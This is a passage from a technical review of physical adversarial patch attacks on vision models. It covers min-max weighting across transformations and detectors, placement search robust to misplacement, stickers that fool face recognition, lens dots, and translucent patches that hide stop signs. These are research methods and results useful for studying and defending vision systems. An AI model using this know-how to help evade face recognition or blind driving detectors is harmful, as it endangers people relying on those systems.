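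The theorem assumes that the gradient of each loss changes at most L times as fast as d, for some constant L. The set of allowed changes must be closed, bounded and convex (any weighted average of two allowed changes is also allowed). The step sizes must satisfy α ≤ 1/L and β < 1/γ. The proof also relies on the curvature that the penalty adds, so it does not cover γ = 0, the pure worst case.

A patch would meet the condition on the allowed set, since colours between 0 and 1 form a box. The classifiers in the experiments don't meet the condition on the gradients, because they use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, so no constant L exists. A stationary point can also be a poor attack. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the two alternating steps to settle down, but the case for the method rests on the experiments.

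### The CIFAR-10 test

The main test of transformations used CIFAR-10 images. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 and ran for 20 iterations, with γ = 10 and β = 1/100. Each image had six versions: the original, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a brightness change of 0.1, a gamma correction of 1.3 (which darkens mid-tones), and a central crop of 80% of the width and height, enlarged to the original size. The paper's earlier version gives the exact transformation settings.

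Wang and colleagues trained four classifiers: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutional layers, and three small convolutional networks. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all six versions of an image.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Success on all six, equal weights | Success on all six, min-max weights | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
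| MLP | 55.36% | 55.88% | 60.03% | 7.43% |
| All-CNNs | 84.18% | 72.21% | 77.43% | 7.23% |
| LeNet | 64.95% | 56.51% | 63.58% | 12.51% |
| LeNetV2 | 74.89% | 61.13% | 67.49% | 10.40% |

The mean relative gain is 9.39%, or 5.7 percentage points. The success rates probably include images that a classifier gets wrong without an attack, because the paper reports plain test accuracy on the altered images. The MLP misclassifies almost 45% of the unaltered images. The difference between the two attacks is therefore more informative than either success rate.

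Most of the gain came from the horizontal flip and the crop, which were hard for the averaging attack. LeNet's accuracy on flipped images fell from 21.88% to 14.75%, and LeNetV2's from 20.47% to 13.18%. In exchange for this robustness, the attack became slightly weaker on the original images, where accuracy rose by 0.73 to 1.34 percentage points.

The hardest version does not account for all the failures. Under the averaging attack, LeNet still classified 21.88% of the flipped images correctly. If the attack had been perfect on the other five versions, it would have succeeded on all six versions for 78.12% of the images, but the actual figure was 56.51%. The attack must therefore have failed on different versions for different images. One fixed set of weights could not suit them all, which is a reason to choose the weights separately for each image, as the paper's formula does.

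The weighted attack also had a slightly higher success rate averaged over the six versions, for instance 88.63% against 87.26% on LeNet. This is surprising, because the other attack optimises the plain average. The reason is probably that the other attack averages a loss instead of a success rate. The loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and it keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 50. Widening the lead on a version that already fools the classifier therefore counts as much as making progress on one that does not. The weighted attack counteracts this by putting less weight on the easy versions.

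The loss in average success can be larger when a single change has to do more. In another CIFAR-10 test, one change had to work on every image in a group. With groups of ten, the min-max weights raised the rate of fooling the All-CNNs classifier on all ten images from 4.50% to 11.80%, but the share of individual images that fooled it fell from 71.22% to 65.64%. With groups of two, both rates rose. Relative gains can also be misleading. For groups of ten on GoogLeNet, a larger network, the paper reports a gain of "600%" for an increase from 0.40% to 2.40%.

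Wang and colleagues report that their attack takes 1.31 times as long as the averaging attack. Some of this extra time is probably avoidable. The weight update and the next step on d both use the losses at the new d, so one set of model runs is enough for both if the transformations are fixed.

### From a fixed list to continuous jitter

These experiments changed whole images by small amounts, and flipping or cropping moved the attack together with the picture. A patch is confined to a small region but can change its pixels completely, and placement errors move it relative to the scene. The experiments also applied the transformations one at a time. A placement error usually combines a shift with a rotation, and Engstrom and colleagues found such combinations far more harmful than either alone.

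The mean relative gain fell to 4.31% when Wang and colleagues made the transformations random, using crops of random size and applying each of the other changes with a probability of 0.8. Adding a fixed rotation of 30 degrees to the original list had less effect on the gain, which averaged 8.22%, but the rotation made the task harder. For the MLP, the min-max attack's success on all versions fell from 60.03% to 52.31%.

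The smaller gain may be partly due to how the formula treats random transformations. For these, F_i is the mean loss over all draws, so the method takes the worst case across categories but the average within each one. If rotation is one category and a patch fails only at angles near 4 degrees, the mean over all angles hides the failure, and the weights cannot adjust for it.

A tester could avoid this by making each item on the list a single setting, such as one of the 16 corners of the jitter set described earlier. Each step would then take up to 16 model runs and 16 gradients, as much computation as averaging over 16 samples. Using the strict minimum takes the same 16 runs but only one gradient. The weighted version computes more gradients but takes smoother steps, and it needs fewer than 16 gradients when the projection sets some weights to zero.

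The list of transformations has to stay short, because the attack runs the model on every one of them at each step. The robot attack of Pang and colleagues places a patch of 50 by 50 pixels anywhere in an image of 224 by 224, which allows 30,625 whole-pixel positions. Keeping a weight for each would mean running the model tens of thousands of times per step. Their optimisation draws 8 positions in each of 3,500 iterations, 28,000 in total, so about 40% of the positions are never tried. Weights are practical for errors of up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, which allow only 49 whole-pixel positions.

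### DOEPatch and weights over detectors

Researchers have applied the method to patches, but they weighted models instead of transformations. The models are object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and give each box a class and a confidence score. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) used min-max optimisation against several detectors at once, and Wang and colleagues describe this extension as inspired by their work. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), min-max optimisation had a much higher worst-case success rate than averaging over the detectors.

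*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) optimises patches to stop detectors from finding people. Its loss adds up the confidence scores of the "person" boxes. It sets the weights using the same penalised objective and projection, with one weight per detector and γ = 0.1. By the rule above, a detector gets all the weight once its loss exceeds the others by 0.1, so the method is close to pure worst-case optimisation unless the losses are nearly equal. Each detector's loss is averaged over random rotations, shifts and lighting changes.

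The most informative comparison involves YOLOv3, which predicts all its boxes in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Tan and colleagues tried five fixed pairs of weights as well as the moving weights. The figures below are average precision, which measures how well a detector finds people, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Weight on Faster R-CNN / YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
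|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.00% | 91.04% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 82.66% | 50.29% |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 82.71% | 47.83% |
| 0.15 / 0.85 | 82.06% | 54.83% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 66.08% | 68.85% |
| 0.05 / 0.95 | 40.25% | 76.45% |
| Moving weights | 45.09% | 47.10% |

With equal weights, the patch hardly affected YOLOv3. Increasing the weight on YOLOv3 eventually made the patch effective there, but it then lost most of its effect on Faster R-CNN. No fixed pair of weights brought both scores below 68%, while adjusting the weights during optimisation brought both below 48%. The resulting patch was still less effective on YOLOv3 than a patch made for YOLOv3 alone, which lowered the score to 32.89%.

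For YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are similar to each other, the moving weights did only a little better than the plain average (13.19% against 15.62%, and 29.20% against 36.27%). Weights seem to help most when the settings differ greatly in difficulty. The comparison somewhat favours the moving weights, because Tan and colleagues tuned their step size on the pair in the table.

Worst-case weights over detectors did not make the patch tolerant of other changes. When people wore the patches in front of a camera, the best of three fooled YOLOv2 in 53% of images at 2 to 4 metres. At 8 to 10 metres all three failed, because the patch appeared small and blurred. Weighting distances as well might not have helped. If no pattern works at 10 metres, the loss there stays high, so the optimiser keeps adding weight to that distance and taking it from distances where the patch could succeed. A worst-case objective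 therefore needs a jitter set that leaves out settings where no patch can work, or a γ large enough to keep some weight on the others.

### The 2026 criticism

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe DOEPatch as "primarily energy-driven rather than detection-aware". "Energy" is Tan and colleagues' term for the total that their patch lowers, and Zhu and colleagues object that lowering it may not exploit a detector's specific weaknesses. They instead multiply the average object confidence by a classification loss. They compare their attack with four earlier ones but not with DOEPatch, so they provide no direct evidence for the criticism, which concerns the choice of loss and not the min-max weighting.

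Zhu and colleagues subtract the slope of the loss from their own weights, where Wang and colleagues add it, so a detector that is hard to fool loses weight. For example, with two equal weights of 0.5, losses of 2 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4, or 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling them to add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues say they want to avoid focusing too much on models with large losses. This may keep one hard-to-fool detector from dominating, but it gives up the protection for the worst case.

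In their tests the weights made little difference. Removing them raised the detectors' mean average precision, which averages the same kind of score over all object classes, by 0.29 points on YOLOv5, 0.39 on Faster R-CNN and 0.10 on SSD, which was not used in the optimisation. Removing the classification loss weakened the attack by almost 5 points on Faster R-CNN but made it slightly stronger on the other two. These results provide little evidence about min-max weights, since none of the runs moved weight towards the hardest detector.

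## Choosing a position and angle that tolerate misplacement

An attacker can also keep the pattern fixed and choose only its position and angle. With so few unknowns, a program can examine much of the jitter set around every candidate placement. Engineers have long worked on this kind of problem and call the jitter implementation error. Nobody builds a part exactly as designed, and the best design on paper may perform badly when its dimensions are slightly off.

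### Stepping away from bad neighbours

Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2010), in *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems*, developed a method for finding error-tolerant designs when performance is computed by simulation. From a candidate design, it finds the small errors that do the most harm, then moves the design away from all of them at once. The method minimises the worst-case value of a function f, which for a patch would be −J, over all errors of length up to Γ. With two unknowns, the jitter set is a disc of radius Γ around the candidate x.

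Hughes, Goerigk and Wright (2018), in *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*, set out the steps. The program runs several gradient ascents on f inside the disc and records every point it evaluates. It marks as bad each recorded point h in the disc whose cost is within a tolerance σ of the highest cost found. Then it looks for the direction d that points away from all the bad points:

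minimise β over d and β, subject to

||d|| ≤ 1

d · (h − x) / ||h − x|| ≤ β for every bad point h

β ≤ −ε

When d has length 1, the left-hand side of the second condition is the cosine of the angle between d and the line from x to h. Minimising the largest cosine maximises the smallest of these angles. Because ε is a small positive number, the last condition requires every angle to exceed 90 degrees. This is a second-order cone programme, which standard software can solve quickly without further runs of the simulation or the model under attack.

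The step has to be just long enough to put every bad point out of reach of the jitter:

ρ = largest value, over the bad points h, of d · (h − x) + √( (d · (h − x))² − ||h − x||² + Γ² )

*Particle Swarm Metaheuristics for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (Hughes, Goerigk and Dokka, 2020) prints this formula with the smallest value, which would end the step as soon as one bad point was out of reach.

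Suppose a patch has two attack parameters, its sideways position and its angle. As before, one unit is 3 pixels of position or 5 degrees of angle, and Γ = 1. The inner search finds two bad points, one for a shift to the right and one for a clockwise tilt.

| | Shifted patch | Tilted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 pixels right | 2.5 degrees clockwise |
| Scaled coordinates | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
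| Cosine of the angle with d | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Step that puts it out of reach | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The best direction is d = (−0.71, −0.71), which makes an angle of 135 degrees with the directions to both the shifted and the tilted patch. A step of 0.58 moves the intended placement 1.2 pixels to the left and 2.1 degrees anticlockwise. This puts the tilted patch exactly at the edge of the new disc and the shifted patch outside it. With a step of 0.26, the tilted patch would still be well inside.

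The program then searches the new disc for bad points and repeats the procedure. With two unknowns, one can check by hand whether any direction leads away from all the bad points. If lines are drawn from x to each bad point and the widest gap between neighbouring lines exceeds 180 degrees, the best direction runs through the middle of that gap. If three bad points lie at 10, 130 and 250 degrees, the widest gap is 120 degrees, so every move brings the patch closer to at least one of them. If no such direction exists, the program changes σ within a limit, since a smaller σ leaves fewer points to avoid, and stops if it still finds none. *ARRTOC* (2023), which applies the method to industrial process control, has the same stopping rule.

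The step direction depends only on the positions of the bad points, not on the gradient of f at each one, because the jitter set is a disc. If the worst point h lies on the rim of the disc, the cost cannot rise along the rim from there, so the gradient at h points straight outwards, from x towards h. By Danskin's theorem, a small move at more than 90 degrees to that direction lowers the worst-case cost. If h lies inside the disc, the gradient there is zero and a tiny move leaves the worst-case cost unchanged, so the step must be long enough to exclude h from the disc.

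The argument fails when each parameter has its own limit, which makes the jitter set a box. Suppose the worst error is the corner (1, 1), where the slope is (4, 0.5). The direction (0.5, −1) is more than 90 degrees from the corner, yet moving along it raises the cost at a rate of 1.5. A tester would therefore need the actual slopes to use the cone programme with separate limits. A disc of radius 1 is also a weaker requirement than the box, because it leaves out errors in which both parameters are near their limits. A disc large enough to include them would also contain pure shifts of 4.2 pixels and pure rotations of 7.1 degrees. Hughes, Goerigk and Wright cite work that considers it too pessimistic to assume that every error reaches its limit at once.

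### What the search costs

Bertsimas and colleagues' test problem is to minimise a polynomial in two variables, each between −1 and 4, with errors of up to 0.5. (Hughes, Goerigk and Wright misprint the sign of the polynomial's y⁶ term, which has to be positive to give their own results.) The lowest value is −20.8, at the point (2.8, 4.0), but an increase of 0.5 in either variable raises it to about 29. The point with the best worst case is at about (−0.18, 0.29), where the value is −0.65 without error and 4.3 after the worst one. Choosing this point instead raises the value without error by about 20 and lowers the worst case by about 25.

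Most of the computation goes into the inner searches. Bertsimas and colleagues recommended running n + 1 gradient ascents around every candidate, where n is the number of unknowns. Hughes and colleagues estimate that this takes several thousand function evaluations per candidate for a problem with 100 unknowns. A patch with two position coordinates and an angle has three unknowns, so it needs only four ascents. At ten steps each, that is 40 model runs and 40 gradients per candidate, the same as the inner search with four starts discussed earlier.

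In their 2018 experiments, Hughes and colleagues replaced the ascents with 100 random points around each candidate and allowed 10,000 evaluations in total, enough for about 100 candidates. Random points need no gradients, which suits an attacker who can only query a model. But if the patch fails in 2% of the jitter set, all 100 points miss the failures about 13% of the time. *Derivative-free robust optimization by outer approximations* presents another gradient-free method for min-max problems, which samples from a possibly infinite set of errors.

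The descent-direction search is local, so it too needs random restarts. Hughes, Goerigk and Wright proposed a global alternative. Their program keeps every point it has found with an objective value at least as high as the lowest worst case so far. It next tries the centre of the largest empty circle, the largest circle in the search space that contains none of these points. If a sampled error around the new candidate gives an objective value above the lowest worst case, the program abandons the candidate at once, since it cannot improve on that worst case.

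In one run on the polynomial, this method used fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 evaluations before no empty circle with a radius above Γ remained, meaning that every other placement had a known bad point within a distance of Γ. The chosen placement's own worst case is still only an estimate from 100 samples. Hughes and colleagues report that the method considerably outperformed restarted descent directions, especially with many unknowns. In the 2020 paper, their combination of both ideas with particle swarms, in which many candidates move at once, guided by one another's results, beat the earlier methods in almost 80% of cases. Because position and angle involve so few unknowns, the simpler methods may well be enough.

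### Counting survivors in the Region-Wise Attack

Attackers have also searched near a chosen location for one that tolerates more misplacement. *Region-Wise Attack* (Luo and Xu, 2019) attacks image classifiers using only queries, without access to gradients. Its perturbation is a region of uniform colour. To cause any wrong answer, the attack starts with the whole image covered, tries several ways of halving the region, keeps the half that most lowers the probability of the correct class, and repeats until the region is small enough. To get a particular wrong class, it starts with small regions and doubles them.

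Luo and Xu then adjust the location, because an attacker cannot be expected to place the region precisely. The program moves the region r by m pixels in one of eight directions d (left, right, up, down and the four diagonals) and solves

(m, d) = arg max over m in M, d in D of (number of images x in X on which the moved region r_{m,d} succeeds) / |X|

where M is the set of distances, D the eight directions and X a set of test images. The winning move gives the final location.

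Luo and Xu explain this as a search for the location that tolerates the most misplacements, but the formula does something different. It scores each moved location by how many images the attack succeeds on there, without moving the region again to see what happens around that location. With a single image, every successful location would score 1, whether it was in the middle of a successful area or at its edge. A formula that matched the explanation would count, for each location s,

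C(s) = number of pairs (m, d) for which the attack still succeeds at s + m d

The count C is still an average-case objective rather than a true minimum, because dividing it by the number of pairs gives the average success rate over the moves, with each success scored 1 and each failure 0. The table compares four invented locations, using one distance and eight directions. The margin is the probability of the wrong class minus that of the correct one, so a positive margin means success.

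| Location | Margins after the eight moves | Moves survived | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 in seven, −0.40 in one | 7 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.05 in six, −0.05 in two | 6 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.01 in all eight | 8 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.20 in all eight | 8 | 0.20 |

A has the higher count, but B has the higher minimum, and a small improvement to the pattern might make the attack at B survive every move. C and D have the same count, although a little extra blur or glare could defeat the attack at C. The two objectives are only guaranteed to rank two locations the same way when the attack survives every move at one and not at the other.

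Both depend on which moves the program tries. Moving 1, 2 or 3 pixels in each of the eight directions covers 24 of the 48 other whole-pixel positions within 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. The program does not try a shift of 1 pixel across and 2 down, for example, or any rotation. The effect of a one-pixel shift also depends on the size of the image. Luo and Xu's traffic-sign classifier took images of 64 by 64 pixels, so 3 pixels is almost 5% of the width.

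The published results do not show how much the adjustment helps against misplacement. Luo and Xu tested it together with another change, which selects regions by their average effect over many photographs of the object under different conditions. They took 100 photographs of each of three road signs and applied ten strengths of blur or contrast change to each, neither of which moves the region on the sign. With both adjustments, the average success rate rose from about 64% to 88% for a chosen wrong class and from about 83% to 95% for any wrong class. (They report these as relative gains of 36% and 15%, but the differences are about 24 and 13 percentage points.) The only other comparison is a single example, at a distance of 1 metre and an angle of 15 degrees, in which the attack failed without the adjustments and succeeded with them.

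### Why successful sticker positions cluster

In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) took ordinary cartoon stickers and optimised only their position and rotation angle, mainly against face recognition models, which match a photograph to a person's identity. They could see the model's scores but not its gradients, and they excluded positions that would cover facial features such as the eyes or mouth.

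Before designing a search, they tried one sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections. Among the faces on which some position fooled the FaceNet model, the successful positions formed clusters on 96.5% in one collection and 97.8% in the other. About 60% of these faces had a single cluster and about 37% had several. As the sticker moved away from the best position, the probability of the wrong identity fell and that of the right one rose.

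The paper reports the clustering but does not explain it. A likely reason is that a sticker moved by one pixel still covers almost the same part of the face, and an ordinary sticker has no model-specific fine detail that a small shift could disrupt. The attack objective is much smoother here than the loss that Engstrom and colleagues plotted for rotations and shifts of whole images, so a local search is more likely to succeed.

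Wei and colleagues use differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. Their population has 120 placements, each consisting of a position and an angle. Crossover produces some new candidates by adding half the difference between two randomly chosen placements to the best one. A neighbour search produces others by trying eight positions one step away from each of the better placements and keeping the best. The better of each pair of old and new candidates survives. When the model's two most probable identities are nearly tied, the objective changes from lowering the right identity's score to raising the runner-up's.

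The table shows the share of faces on which one of the stickers produced a wrong identity. The last column gives the average number of queries for successful attacks on FaceNet.

| Search | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | Queries, FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain differential evolution | 29.03% | 21.88% | 31.83% | 1,107 |
| With changing objective | 41.96% | 34.38% | 38.12% | 764 |
| With neighbour search | 54.81% | 41.67% | 55.59% | 871 |
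| With both | 76.26% | 64.08% | 69.82% | 478 |
| Every position, 30 angles | 79.52% | 67.31% | 73.89% | 11,640 |

The neighbour search helped more than the changing objective on all three models. With both, the search came within about 4 points of the result from trying every position at 30 angles, and it used a small fraction of the queries.

None of this optimises for tolerance, because the objective is the score at the intended placement. Wei and colleagues deliberately left out averaging over transformations. They argue that averaging takes a lot of computation, and that position and angle carry over from simulation to a real object more reliably than printed colours do. They also argue that small errors are harmless because positions near a successful one tend to succeed too.

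Successful positions cluster, so a placement found by the search plausibly tolerates small shifts, but this is not guaranteed. The search stops at the first success, which may be at the edge of a cluster, where a shift of one pixel can make the attack fail. Cluster size also matters. If the successful positions form a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the patch can shift by up to 3 pixels in each direction, only the central 4 by 4 positions are safe, 16 out of 100. A 6 by 6 cluster has no safe position. Trying every position, as the paper does for its comparison, gives a map from which a tester could count the safe positions. The most tolerant placement would be the centre of the largest circle on that map that contains no failures.

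The neighbour search already makes eight of the queries that such a check needs. It uses the best of the eight results to decide where to go next, and the worst could be used to estimate the tolerance to an error of one step. Excluded positions complicate matters further, because a sticker meant for a spot just beside the eye may end up partly over it. To handle errors that lead outside the permitted region, Hughes, Goerigk and Wright describe either evaluating the objective there too or shrinking the region by the size of the largest error.

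Wei and colleagues cite an experiment on head pose as evidence of robustness. Nine people wore a sticker and turned their heads on video, and the attack succeeded in 93% to 98% of frames against FaceNet, 83% to 91% against SphereFace and 82% to 87% against CosFace. The sticker stayed in the same place on the face, so the experiment provides little evidence about misplacement. It also shows that clustering does not protect against every error, because success rates were 36 to 50 percentage points lower when the simulation did not model how a flat sticker bends on a curved face.

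### Patterns tied to a position

In a follow-up, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) optimised a patch's pattern and position together. They first fixed a patch at one place on a face and optimised its colours. The patterns tended to resemble a nearby facial feature, such as an eye or an eyebrow, in an altered shape. They then moved the finished pattern to every permitted position. The successful positions again clustered, this time around the place where the pattern had been optimised, and the wrong identity's score fell as the pattern moved away.

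An attacker who optimises the pattern first can change its position only a little afterwards. One method chooses both together. A neural network proposes a position, and the program computes a pattern for it using the gradients of other face recognition models. The program then uses the attacked model's score as a reward to adjust the network's proposals. The method fooled FaceNet on 96.65% of faces, with 11 queries on average, and the newer ArcFace50 on 72.09%. A method that alternated between position and pattern reached 76.82% and 61.59% respectively. Part of the advantage probably comes from the gradients of the other models, since the alternating method in this comparison had to estimate its gradients from queries.

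The objective again contains no jitter. To make the pattern less sensitive to position, the program shrinks it to half its size during the optimisation and then enlarges it by interpolation. This removes detail that alternates from pixel to pixel, which a half-pixel shift would erase. Wei and colleagues write that this worked better than penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, but give no figures.

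They then measured tolerance directly, which the sticker paper had not done. In simulation, they shifted the finished 25-by-30-pixel patches by 2, 3 and 5 pixels and rotated them by 5 and 15 degrees. The table gives the share of faces that the model still misidentified.

| Error | FaceNet | ArcFace50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65% | 72.09% |
| Shift of 2 pixels | 96.65% | 71.36% |
| Shift of 3 pixels | 90.59% | 56.91% |
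| Shift of 5 pixels | 79.24% | 53.11% |
| Rotation of 5 degrees | 93.12% | 63.85% |
| Rotation of 15 degrees | 83.21% | 53.20% |

Wei and colleagues report that a 5-degree rotation lowers the success rate by 2.96 points on FaceNet and 8.23 on ArcFace50, and consider this good enough for tests with real faces. (Most of their falls for FaceNet imply a starting rate of 96.08%. Measured from 96.65%, the fall at 5 degrees is 3.53 points.) A shift of 2 pixels has almost no effect on either model, but on ArcFace50 a third pixel lowers the rate by over 14 points, which a test that stopped at 2 pixels would miss.

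Rotating a patch of this size by 5 degrees moves its corners by 1.7 pixels and every other point by less, but it reduced success more than a 2-pixel shift did on both models. Blurring from interpolation may explain this, since whole-pixel shifts avoid it. How far the corners move is therefore only a rough way to compare errors of different kinds.

These rates come from attacks that were not optimised for tolerance, on models from before 2022, so they are most useful as a baseline for methods that are. The paper gives one success rate for each shift distance, without stating the direction of the shift or whether the rate averages over several directions, so these are not worst-case rates. The share of faces on which a patch tolerates a 3-pixel shift in every direction cannot be higher than the success rate for the worst direction, and may be much lower.

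Because the shift and rotation were tested separately, it is also unclear how many attacks worked in both tests. On ArcFace50, 56.91% of attacks worked after the 3-pixel shift and 63.85% after the 5-degree rotation, so the share that worked in both could be anywhere from 20.76% to 56.91%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. On FaceNet the range is 83.71% to 90.59%. Neither range covers a patch that is shifted and rotated at the same time, which Wei and colleagues did not test.

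## Translucency as an attack parameter

The face patches in the last experiments were opaque, so the skin underneath had no effect on the result. A translucent patch blends with its background, so an error in its opacity changes the blend across the whole patch.

### How an opacity error changes the image

The blended image changes linearly with the opacity a, so its derivative with respect to a, m (p − x), does not depend on a. An opacity error of e therefore changes each pixel by exactly e m (p − x). The error moves the image along the straight line from the original picture (a = 0) to the picture with a fully opaque patch (a = 1).

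The change depends on the background x, so the same opacity error can weaken the attack on one scene and strengthen it on another. For example, a patch pixel might have a brightness of 0.6 and an opacity that falls from 0.5 to 0.4, with J rising by 2 for each unit of brightness at that pixel in all three scenes.

| Background | Pixel at opacity 0.5 | Pixel at opacity 0.4 | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
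| 0.2 (dark) | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 (same as patch) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 (bright) | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.06 |

Shifting a patch can change its pixels more than a small opacity error can. If the rows of an opaque patch alternate between 0.9 and 0.3, moving it by one pixel can change every pixel by 0.6, while an opacity error of 0.1 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.1 and leaves the pattern in place. *TAPDreamer* (2026), which attacks a model that controls a simulated robot, reports an extreme case of misplacement. Patches optimised for each of four positions cut the robot's success rate to 0%. When the patch made for the upper-left corner was copied to the other three corners, the robot succeeded in 93.5% to 95% of trials, about as often as with a random patch.

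Opacity errors matter most for faint patches. The patch's contribution to the image is x' − x = a m (p − x), so an error e in the opacity a multiplies that contribution by (a + e)/a. If the opacity falls by 0.1, the patch keeps 87.5% of its contribution at an intended opacity of 0.8, but only 67% at 0.3.

The attack objective J is not linear in opacity because the model is nonlinear, so the worst-case opacity could lie anywhere in the allowed range. The inner problem is still easy because it has only one unknown. Testing errors from −0.1 to 0.1 in steps of 0.02 takes 11 model runs.

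### Dots on a camera lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, attacked a classifier through the camera's lens instead of the object. A small opaque dot on the lens appears in the photograph as a blurred, translucent spot, and it appears over every scene. They model a dot of colour g by giving each pixel its own opacity α:

x'(i, j) = (1 − α(i, j)) x(i, j) + α(i, j) g

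α(i, j) = α_max exp(−d^β)

d = ((i − i_c)² + (j − j_c)²) / r²

The dot is centred at (i_c, j_c), where its opacity is α_max. The radius r sets how far the dot spreads, and β sets how abruptly it fades. At a distance r from the centre, d is 1 and the opacity is 37% of α_max for any β. The table uses α_max = 0.3 and r = 40 pixels, as in one of the paper's illustrations.

| Distance from centre | Opacity, β = 1 | Opacity, β = 3 |
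|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 pixels | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 40 pixels | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 60 pixels | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With β = 1, such a dot tolerates small shifts well. Its opacity changes by at most 0.0064 per pixel of distance, so a shift of 3 pixels changes the opacity at any point by less than 0.02. An error of 0.1 in α_max changes the opacity at the centre by 0.1. For a smooth dot, jitter in opacity therefore probably matters more than jitter in position.

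Several dots are applied one after another, so where two dots of opacity 0.3 overlap, the background keeps a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If both opacities fall to 0.2, that weight rises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Because both factors change together, the image is no longer exactly linear in an opacity error that the dots share.

An unrestricted search over these parameters would find dots that no lens could produce. Li and colleagues therefore photographed the same scene with and without a real dot, and adjusted the model's parameters to maximise the structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two pictures look, between the simulated picture and the real one. They used 50 dots to find one shared set of values for α_max, β and r, which they then fixed. The attack could vary only each dot's position and its colour, from a set of ten.

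Gradients alone were of little use, even for the fit. If the simulated dot does not overlap the real one, moving it slightly does not improve the match, so the gradient does not show which way to move it. Li and colleagues started the fit near the known position of the dot and adjusted one group of parameters at a time. For the attack, they tried all 20,250 combinations of ten colours and a 45 by 45 grid of positions for one dot, kept the best, and went on to the next dot. They used gradients only to fine-tune the positions at the end. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that gradient searches over position get stuck.

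The attack has to work on every image of a class, such as keyboards. Its objective is the classifier's loss for the correct class minus its loss for the intended wrong class, summed over a set of training images. The results below are from the version published at the ICML conference in 2019 and concern ResNet-50, a standard classifier at the time.

| Test | Dots | Correct class without / with dots | Intended wrong class |
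|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard as mouse, simulated | 6 | 85% / 48% | 36% |
| Street sign as guitar pick, simulated | 6 | 64% / 32% | 34% |
| 50 classes as 50 others, simulated | 6 | 74% / 42% | 31% |
| Keyboard as mouse, simulated | 10 | not given | 49.6% |
| Five videos through a real lens, average | 6 | not given / 27% | 52% |

The abstract's headline figure of 49.6% is the simulated result for ten dots and a single pair of classes. The rate is higher in the videos, which use fewer dots, probably because each video shows one object from changing angles, while the simulated tests use many objects. When Li and colleagues let the search choose any opacity, radius and colour, the classifier labelled 83% of street signs as projectors. That attack was too opaque to go unnoticed and needed colours that a transparent sticker cannot reproduce.

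Li and colleagues did not test or optimise against errors in opacity, though their observations suggest that such errors occur. Below a certain size, shrinking a dot on the lens makes its spot in the photograph more transparent but not smaller, so a small error in the dot's size becomes an error in opacity. Fitting α_max separately for each of the 50 dots would show how much it varies, and a jitter set could be based on that spread.

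The max-min version would be

maximise over positions and colours: minimum over e from −0.1 to 0.1 of [ mean over images x of J(x; α_max + e) ]

Nobody appears to have tried worst-case optimisation over translucency. The minimum over opacity errors goes outside the mean over scenes because the dots keep the same opacity from one photograph to the next. If the dark and bright backgrounds in the example with the patch pixel of 0.6 are two scenes, losing 0.1 of opacity changes J by −0.08 and +0.06, an average of −0.01. Gaining 0.1 reverses the signs, so the worst error lowers the average J by 0.01. With the minimum inside the mean, each scene would get its own worst error and the average would fall by 0.07, which is too pessimistic for a fixed sticker. If each of six dots could have its own error, the inner problem would have six unknowns and 64 corners.

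### The Translucent Patch

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to object detectors. Their patch should hide every stop sign from the detector while leaving other objects visible to it. It consists of several oval spots, with an opacity of

α = α_max (1 − s d^β)

inside each spot, where d is again the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius. With their settings of α_max = 0.4, s = 0.9 and β = 2.5, the opacity is 0.40 at the centre, 0.39 halfway to the edge and 0.04 at the edge. The spots are therefore nearly uniform inside, with a steep rim.

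| Parameter | Li and colleagues | Zolfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Peak opacity α_max | fitted to photographs, then fixed | set by hand |
| Fade | fitted to photographs, then fixed | set by hand |
| Radius | fitted to photographs, then fixed | optimised between limits set by hand |
| Outline | circle | oval, with its slant optimised |
| Colour | chosen from ten | optimised, with a penalty for unprintable colours |
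| Position | optimised | optimised |

The loss has four parts. The detector's confidence in the stop sign has the largest weight, 0.74. The other parts are the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the change in confidence for other objects, and a penalty on colours. All the optimised parameters are continuous, so Zolfi and colleagues could use gradients throughout, starting from random values.

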